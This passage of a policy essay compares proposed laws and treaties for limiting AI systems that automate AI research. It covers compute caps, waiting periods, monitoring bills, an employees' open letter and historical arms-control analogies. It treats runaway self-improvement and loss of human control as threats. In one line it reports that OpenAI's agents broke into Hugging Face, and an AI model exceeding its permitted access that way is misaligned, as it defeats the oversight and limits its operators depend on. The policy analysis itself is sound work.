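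Under the bill, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the compute used for frontier research and development. It could also delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill could lead to limits on how fast capabilities advance, or even on how far.

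Press accounts differ on what kind of work the California bill's compute cap would cover, which would greatly affect how strict the law was. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a cap on compute for recursive self-improvement, whereas Newsweek and Mowshowitz describe one on all AI research and development. The broader cap would avoid the need to decide which experiments count as self-improvement, but it would also limit experiments that people designed and ran without AI assistance.

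The other difference is when the limits would begin. The same Focal News report describes a cap and a waiting period that the office would review every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes powers that the office could use only after making certain findings and considering less burdensome options. If the office first had to establish that AI was advancing dangerously fast, companies could dispute its evidence, for example by pointing to the wide range around METR's estimate for Anthropic.

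A cap on the share of compute used for research also weakens quickly when companies are growing fast. Suppose a company uses half of its million chips for research, and the state then limits research to 40%. The company has to move 100,000 chips to other work, but once it has 1.25 million chips, it can again use 500,000 for research. If its stock of chips doubled every nine months, this would take about three months. The office would have to keep lowering the share to hold research compute at the same level.

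A proportional cap also rewards companies for expanding their other business. At a limit of 40%, every three extra chips that serve customers allow two more for research, so the cap would restrain a company with many customers less than one that mainly does research. The pseudonymous AI commentator Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but, according to Mowshowitz, worries about fractional caps. An absolute limit would not reward expansion in this way, although better software would still let researchers do more with each chip.

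The waiting period comes closer to the original concern about agents because it applies to new models that a company wants to use to train other models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines federal legislation but is not a bill. His outline includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. It would also require outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

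A fixed wait would have little effect on slow progress but a large effect on fast progress. Suppose building the next model takes 180 days with the old model's help, and the new model makes the work faster. The table shows how long the next generation would take if researchers had to use the old model until the wait ended.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
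| 1.2 times | 150 days | 160 days | 165 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 72 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait makes the next generation take 10% longer if the speed-up is modest, and more than five times as long if it is tenfold. This is useful because nobody has to predict whether progress will explode. If it doesn't, the wait slows it fairly little, and if it does, each generation still takes at least as long as the wait. Ord's point that fixed delays prevent the growth curve from becoming vertical also applies here.

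The example assumes that the company obeys the spirit of the rule. Under Amodei's version, a company could make many small upgrades and argue that none was "much stronger" than the one before. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its waiting period. A company might also use the new model to write training data for the old one, and so gain some of the new model's benefit early. The law would have to count writing training data as helping to build a model.

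AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on the same day, would strengthen SB 53, California's existing law on frontier AI, but sets no speed limit. Mowshowitz reports that it would cover models above 10^25 FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Newsweek adds that developers would have to assess and address such risks before using a model internally and before releasing it. The internal-use requirement would cover the research a company does with a new model before release. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

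AB 1 sets a much higher threshold than the MIRI proposal. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would be too large to train under the treaty but too small for AB 1 to cover. SB 27 may be more selective still. Becker said it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, but did not name them. A short list of companies protects hospitals, banks and start-ups better than any definition of a narrow application could. But somebody would have to measure which companies were moving fastest, and a secretive one might escape the list because outsiders could not see its progress.

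Neither bill has gone beyond introduction. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Mowshowitz supports both bills, though he would have considered SB 27 too risky a year earlier. A federal law could override them. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would impose a three-year block on state laws aimed specifically at AI model development, but nobody has formally introduced it.

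### Monitoring without a restriction

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced by Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would start by collecting information. It directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own. Whitesides's press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says federal evaluators would test a frontier model's "ability to autonomously conduct AI research and development" before the model is released.

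That phrase describes the target of the original proposal better than most of the bans do, because it concerns AI research specifically and "autonomously" excludes a chatbot that only suggests a few lines of code. It still leaves open how long a project the AI must complete and how often it must succeed. These gaps matter less in a monitoring law, because a model just above the line would be subject to a test report rather than a ban.

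Evaluators could also request a company's own figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. This would help with the main weakness of pre-release tests, that they come after months of internal use. But evaluators could not require a company to provide the figures, and the provision applies to companies that have testing agreements with the government. A company that disliked the questions might avoid signing one.

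The bill would restrict nothing, even if the figures showed that research was accelerating sharply. It would help by giving Congress better evidence for a later law, if Congress had time to pass one. Whitesides and Harrigan have introduced the bill in the House, but if Congress does not pass it before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

### The proposals applied to five systems

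The table applies each proposal to the five systems rated earlier. The entries are judgements based on the wording and descriptions of the proposals, and several could change if a single term were defined differently. "Free" means that the particular restriction would not apply to the system.

| Proposal | Protein-structure predictor | Chess engine | AlphaEvolve | Commercial coding agent | Frontier model inside its company |
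|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, training limits | Free or reported, depending on size | Free | Free, but no new Gemini of similar size | Free, but no new model of similar size | Free, but no successor of similar size |
| Treaty, research limits | Free | Free on a sensible reading | Restricted for AI training and chips | Restricted for work on frontier methods | Restricted for most AI research |
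| 2024 red line | Free | Free | Needs approval to improve AI | Needs approval to improve AI | Needs approval to improve AI |
| Superintelligence ban | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free for now |
| Khanna's ban and SB 11 | Free | Free | Unclear | Probably free | Unclear |
| SB 27 | Free | Free | Limited in Google's AI research, if the bill covers Google | Free for ordinary customers | Limited, and delayed when new |
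| Amodei's wait | Free | Free | Delayed if a much stronger Gemini runs it for AI research | Free for ordinary customers | Delayed when much stronger |
| AB 1 | Free | Free | Gemini needs a risk assessment | Model needs a risk assessment | Needs a risk assessment before use |
| Whitesides's bill | Free | Free | Free, but evaluators may test Gemini | Free, but evaluators may test the model | Free, but evaluators may ask for data |

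Every proposal leaves the protein predictor and the chess engine unrestricted or nearly so, which suggests that lawmakers can protect narrow applications without defining them very precisely. The proposals differ much more over the frontier model used inside the company that built it, the case that everyone who fears automated research wants to cover.

The treaty's training limits are both too broad and too narrow. They would stop a company from training a large new model that had no use in AI research, but let it keep the research agents it already had. The treaty's research limits would close most of that gap, but they would also restrict human researchers and perhaps minor repairs. Requiring approval is more moderate, but if a signature at the start of a project is enough, the red line would hardly change what companies do.

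The superintelligence ban is too narrow to restrict AI research agents, since it would cover none of the current ones. The bans on self-improvement could be too narrow or too broad, depending on the definition. A strict definition would cover no known system, while a loose one would stop almost all frontier development. The bans' sponsors may want to stop that development, but a company deserves to know which definition applies before it risks a criminal penalty.

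SB 27's cap on research compute and Amodei's wait for new models are the best fit for the internal frontier model, and neither restricts a bank's coding agent. They differ when a company divides its research among many narrow programs, as Drexler imagined. The cap would count those programs' experiments, whichever tool ran them, while the wait would not cover programs that ran on old models. But the cap would affect all of a company's research equally, whereas the wait would delay only the newest and least understood models.

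None of these proposals restricts general-purpose agents as a category. SB 27's waiting period and Amodei's outline come closest, because they apply to strong new models when a company wants them to do AI research. Whitesides's bill would only measure the ability to do such research. The 2024 red line, Khanna's ban and SB 11 target the improvement of AI by AI. They overlap heavily with a restriction on general agents, because those agents do most of that work today, but they would also apply to a narrow program that did it.

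The other proposals only partly cover general-purpose agents that can assist AI research. AB 1 covers large models and lists self-improvement as one of several dangers. The treaty would restrict training size and research topics to prevent superintelligence, and it covers research agents mainly because they run on large models. The Sanders and Casar bill would affect these agents only if they became superintelligent or if regulators treated building them as an attempt to build superintelligence.

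None of the proposed treaties and laws uses the breadth of a system's abilities as its main test. Most avoid restricting ordinary software by covering only very large models or a handful of companies, which are easier to identify than a general agent. This works while the strongest research agents belong to a few firms with enormous data centres, but it would work less well if a company the rules didn't cover could do the same research with a smaller model.

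## Is this a better target than compute, superintelligence or harmful uses?

The best target depends on which danger a government most wants to prevent. Limiting the agents that do AI research directly addresses the fear of runaway progress. But criminals can misuse AI that does no research, and human researchers might build dangerously capable AI without much help from agents. A government could instead limit all large training runs, ban superintelligence, restrict harmful uses such as cyberattacks, or make companies disclose their research while it prepares stricter rules.

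### What each target covers

A limit on large training runs acts before a model exists, so it covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for. It would block a large model that was good at designing viruses, even if that model was useless for AI research. It would also block a large model for drug discovery unless somebody granted an exemption. Its biggest gap is that it doesn't restrict the use of existing models. A company could still have millions of agents look for better training methods and try them on small models, then use all of those methods at once if the government lifted the limit.

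A ban on superintelligence covers every way of building it, including research by people alone. It costs ordinary businesses almost nothing today, which may help explain its popularity. More than 50,000 people signed the 2025 statement calling for such a ban, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. But unless an agency adds earlier limits, the ban takes effect only at the very end of development. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reports that Senator Sanders also wants to pause advanced AI. A pause would take effect much sooner and cost much more.

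Restrictions on harmful uses cover crimes that people can commit with today's models or with narrow tools. For example, a program that designs toxic proteins may be no help in AI research and too small for any training limit, so restrictions on those targets could miss it. But restrictions on harmful uses apply only once a dangerous ability exists, and they burden security researchers and biologists, as Fable 5's filters did. They also miss a company's own AI research, because it isn't an attack on anyone.

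David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, would rely on product liability, which makes a company pay for the damage its product causes. Strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability avoids the need to define an agent or AI research, but it deters a company only up to what it can pay. Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market valuation of $1.4 trillion in November (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*), and a severe pandemic could cost far more than that.

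Disclosure can begin immediately and places little burden on legitimate work. It prevents nothing by itself, but it would help a government enforce any of the other rules.

The table compares these options with a limit on research agents. The entries are judgements.

| Target | What it covers that the others tend to miss | When it acts | Main cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that do AI research | Faster progress driven by models that companies already have | Before the next, stronger model exists | Slower safety research and engineering |
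| Large training runs | Unforeseen abilities of any large new model | Before training | Large medical and scientific models need exemptions |
| Superintelligence | Every route to it, including human research | At the end of development | Almost none today |
| Harmful uses | Crimes committed with existing models and narrow tools | When somebody attempts misuse, or afterwards | Refusals for security researchers and biologists |
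| Disclosure and preparation | Public ignorance of what happens inside companies | At once, but without stopping anything | Paperwork and some lost secrets |

A limit on research agents is the best suited of the five options to preventing runaway research, because only it acts on the work that drives the feedback loop. It is a poor substitute for restrictions on harmful uses, which a government would need anyway.

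The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said in September 2026 that self-improvement in a closed loop, with no people involved, is arguably a more important and tractable target for restriction than compute thresholds, superintelligence or harm thresholds. He expects people to keep doing the work that connects one task to the next. He considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control, and a closed loop would remove it.

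His target is much narrower than agents that can assist AI research. It would not restrict today's agents, since OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet. Amodei's plan for federal legislation makes a similar distinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists pacing the frontier and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement as separate principles.

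A government could also restrict training runs based on both their size and their purpose. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* calls the ability to do AI research the "most worrying capability". It suggests giving an international project a monopoly on training runs that are both above a compute limit and aimed at automating AI research, designing chips or producing other potentially catastrophic technologies. A large model for cancer screening would remain unrestricted. Only a handful of companies could afford runs that large, so inspectors could watch each one closely. The law wouldn't have to list every forbidden ability, just as laws against financial fraud don't describe every possible fraud.

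The weakness of this combination is that it assumes companies could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. That may be true of AI for cancer screening, but many customers pay for programming, which is hard to separate from AI research. Forethought also acknowledges that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. The combined test would therefore work better for limiting how companies use their largest models than for limiting which models they may train.

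### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that Field describes and Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress, but that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to understand or control them. They say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop what is "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

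Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. Dean Ball, who had criticised Fable 5's hidden limits and now works at OpenAI, signed because he thinks companies need a plan for slowing down even if they never use it. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but thought it understated the danger. He thought security measures and oversight would help little once self-improvement was under way.

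A week later, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the argument in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It identifies three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response.

They find that the first claim is uncertain but has empirical support. Agents can do longer and longer programming tasks, and a simple METR model forecasts that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But they find only limited evidence that partial automation has sped up progress in general. Anthropic's tests suggested that it had, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR's November assessment strengthened the case for an acceleration at Anthropic more than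 for one across the industry.

Fist and colleagues think the second claim is supported more by argument than by measurement, but they cannot rule it out. Automated research could make existing dangers arrive sooner and weaken human oversight. They consider cybersecurity less worrying than biology in one respect, because defenders who get a new model early can use it to fix vulnerable software before attackers have it.

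Their answer to the third claim depends on what "pacing" means. They propose that experts first identify the kinds of automated research likely to be severely dangerous and set thresholds. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to other work, such as serving customers, building applications like AlphaFold, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. Progress under this scheme could still be much faster than it is today. The scheme limits a company's most dangerous research, whether or not the agents involved are general.

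### Why prepare before restricting?

Fist and colleagues recommend 23 measures that the United States could take now, none of which limits AI research. They chose measures that should be cheap or useful even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They also wanted to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, slowing the spread of existing AI, or creating a regulator that would be easy to misuse.

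They also worry that a serious accident could prompt a badly designed response, such as a broad ban on new data centres, which would stop useful work along with dangerous research. The government's existing tools are also blunt. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls.

Six of the 23 measures would develop ways to verify what companies or countries do with their chips, including a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully check. Others would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, let it place staff inside AI companies, and have it write guidelines for a sudden acceleration. Two concern defences against cyberattacks and disease. Seven would extend the American lead, for example through stricter chip export controls and more electricity for data centres.

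Those last seven measures could work against the rest. A longer lead could give the United States time to slow down without falling behind, but more electricity also lets its companies run more research agents. If the government never used that time to slow down, these measures would speed up the research that the others are meant to manage.

Under the plan, a regulator might also not know when a threshold was near. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review the AI's work, and how much better their internal models are than their public ones. But they would make these disclosures voluntary and have Congress require only information about risk management, such as incident reports. They point out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken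 into Hugging Face. Companies could still withhold the research figures a regulator would need, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

Two other proposals would prepare Congress to act. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, calls for a special committee of both chambers and describes the threat from automated AI research as significant and urgent. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector, like those set up after the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission took about 20 months to report, and AI research can change a great deal in that time, so Baird would take some steps at once, such as requiring independent reviewers inside AI companies.

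The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, wants immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) repeats a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to adopt such limits until research has made self-improvement safe. Brakel also wants investment in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China, and opposes any law that would shield AI companies from liability.

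An early limit that proves unnecessary would delay useful research by some months, but waiting too long might make a limit impossible to impose. This favours Brakel's approach. However, nobody can currently check whether companies are obeying the limit, and a dishonest company would gain on the honest ones. The verification measures in the Institute for Progress plan are therefore needed either way. A government could start on them immediately and ask companies for modest voluntary limits in the meantime.

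### The cost to safety research

A limit on research agents could slow AI safety research. The Claude agents that outdid two human researchers were doing safety research. One commentator Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing AI down was pointless, but changed their mind after seeing how much agents helped the best safety researchers. An extra six months might now produce enough safety work to matter. A rule that took the agents away from those researchers would remove much of that benefit.

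The reply is that agents speed up dangerous research too. Suppose that, at the human pace, safety researchers need six more years and dangerous AI is four years away. If agents double the speed of both, safety research takes three years and dangerous AI arrives in two. Banning agents from both kinds of research restores the six and four years. In both cases, dangerous AI arrives before the safety research is done. If only safety researchers may use agents, they finish in three years, one year before dangerous AI arrives.

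The numbers are invented, but they show why an exemption for safety research matters so much. They also leave out laws, inspections and public debate, which agents may not speed up much and which would benefit from a general slowdown even if safety research did not.

Exempting safety research is difficult because the same experiment can make AI both safer and more capable. For example, a reliable way for a weak model to supervise a strong one would make AI safer, but it would also help companies train stronger models on problems that people cannot check. A company could label almost any project as safety research. A regulator might limit this by giving exempt teams a fixed number of chips, letting outsiders choose some of the projects, and requiring publication. But publication would also give competitors useful training methods, so even a well-run exemption would allow some of the research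 that the limit was meant to slow.

### Who would gain power?

A rule that limited only outside users would favour the companies that already lead. Their own researchers would keep the best agents, while start-ups, universities and foreign rivals had to use weaker ones. If agents speed up research as much as some economists think possible, a small lead could grow into a very large one. Fist and colleagues warn that a company whose internal models are better than its public ones could gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. They call these risks speculative, but point to the Dutch East India Company, which killed, enslaved or expelled most of the people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade.

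Supporters of such a rule could answer that giving everyone the best agents creates a different danger, because it lets many careless developers join the race. That is a good reason for some limits on outsiders, but not for exempting the leaders.

Sacks doubts the leaders' motives. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes his view that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Amodei but agrees that an unregulated race is likely to end badly. For that reason, he does not want the head of the company winning the race to set its pace.

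The accusation has some merit. Large companies can afford auditors and permits more easily than small ones, and a company in front may like a rule that stops others from catching up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has long brought such charges. But a rule's details are a better guide to whom it favours than its supporters' motives. A waiting period for strong new models would delay Anthropic's own research and give its competitors time to catch up, while a permit system that only three companies could afford would hold back everyone else. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers and having a public body, not the companies, set the thresholds.

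### Rivals at home and abroad

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so none of them does. A national law can solve this problem within one country. It could also protect companies that want to coordinate, since an agreement to slow down might otherwise break antitrust law, a concern that one signatory of the employees' letter raised. But no American law can bind a Chinese company, and many people oppose restrictions for that reason.

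How much a country would lose depends on how strict its limit is. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and both improve at the same pace. If the Americans slow to half speed, the Chinese catch up in a year. Suppose instead that agents have doubled the American pace while the Chinese pace is unchanged. A limit that removed only the extra speed would leave the Americans six months ahead, with a lead that no longer grows. Only the first limit is a serious sacrifice, at least until Chinese companies automate their research too.

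How quickly Chinese companies catch up also depends partly on American progress. American officials accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, and they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Fist and colleagues propose making such copying harder and tightening controls on chips, which would make a limit in the United States less risky. But if China responded to these controls by investing more in its own chips, the United States would eventually have less influence over how China uses AI.

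Forethought suggests giving other countries a reason to cooperate. If an agreement restricted only AI research and other catastrophic abilities, countries that signed could still have excellent AI for medicine, education and forecasting, so they would have less need to race. A compute limit on all large models would offer them much less. But a government that believed automated research would give it a decisive military advantage might not accept better medicine as compensation, and would want proof that its rival was obeying the agreement.

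### If society changes slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients will still have to wait for clinical trials. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged. They think society should put more effort into resilience, its ability to withstand attacks and accidents, which they consider the most neglected defence.

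They are also cautious about what agents can do, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. Narayanan adds that many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet still need people and deliver new software only moderately faster.

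If even a much better model would take years to transform hospitals or banks, governments would have time to see problems and respond, and most research agents would need no special restriction. Money spent on policing agents might then do more good if it went into repairing vulnerable software or preparing for epidemics.

But slow adoption offers little protection against some of the dangers. Companies that build AI have already reorganised their work around agents, so the feedback loop can run even if hospitals and banks are slow to change. A criminal can also use a capable hacking model whether or not those institutions have adopted AI. Slow adoption may even be a reason to limit research, if institutions take years to put defences in place while AI gains new abilities every few months.

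Their position also makes an exception for the loop itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that treating AI as a normal technology is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, and gives recursive self-improvement as his example. This exception and his preference for regulating closed loops suggest a modest rule that companies may use research agents freely as long as people keep enough understanding and authority to stop the work. The rule would be a small burden on companies now, but it would fail if human review became a formality.

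### Can anyone contain research?

Governments have a poor record of restricting dangerous research when it consists mainly of ideas. In 1954, the United States classified cryptography, the science of codes, as a munition, which put it under the same export controls as tanks and missiles. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and a practical version followed within two years.

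US export controls on encryption became harder to defend as trade moved online. American companies had to sell weaker encryption abroad, programmers printed export-restricted code on T-shirts, and Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program on the internet. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

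Better training methods also spread easily. Many fit in a short paper or a few lines of code, and researchers take them from one employer to the next. The MIRI treaty's ban on publishing certain AI research would therefore be hard to enforce, and in the United States it would also face constitutional difficulties. A limit on how companies use agents and chips would probably be easier to defend in court because it would not stop anyone from publishing an idea.

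Biologists have had some success with voluntary pauses. In 1974, American scientists called for a halt to certain genetic engineering experiments, and a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on safety rules. In 2012, researchers stopped experiments that might make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, planning to wait 60 days but waiting about a year. These pauses gave people time to write rules, but they depended on everyone's goodwill. Soviet scientists carried on with genetic engineering in the 1970s. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then ran a secret weapons programme for two decades with tens of thousands of staff. If a state can hide a programme that large, an AI agreement should not rely on whistleblowers alone for enforcement.

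The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a more useful model. An international organisation verifies that members destroy their weapons. The treaty also sorts chemicals by how much legitimate use they have and sets different disclosure rules for each class. General-purpose agents would belong in the class with major civilian uses. A similar treaty for AI could let people use agents freely for most work but require companies to declare large-scale AI research.

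Nuclear secrecy worked better than the controls on cryptography, though the Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after the United States. Weapons designers needed specific facts that were hard to discover independently and easy for a censor to recognise, and they also needed uranium or plutonium and enormous factories. AI research depends on few facts of that kind, but frontier work does need enormous data centres. A rival who learned OpenAI's best training method could use it within months, but would still need about as many chips as OpenAI has to run 20 million automated AI researchers.
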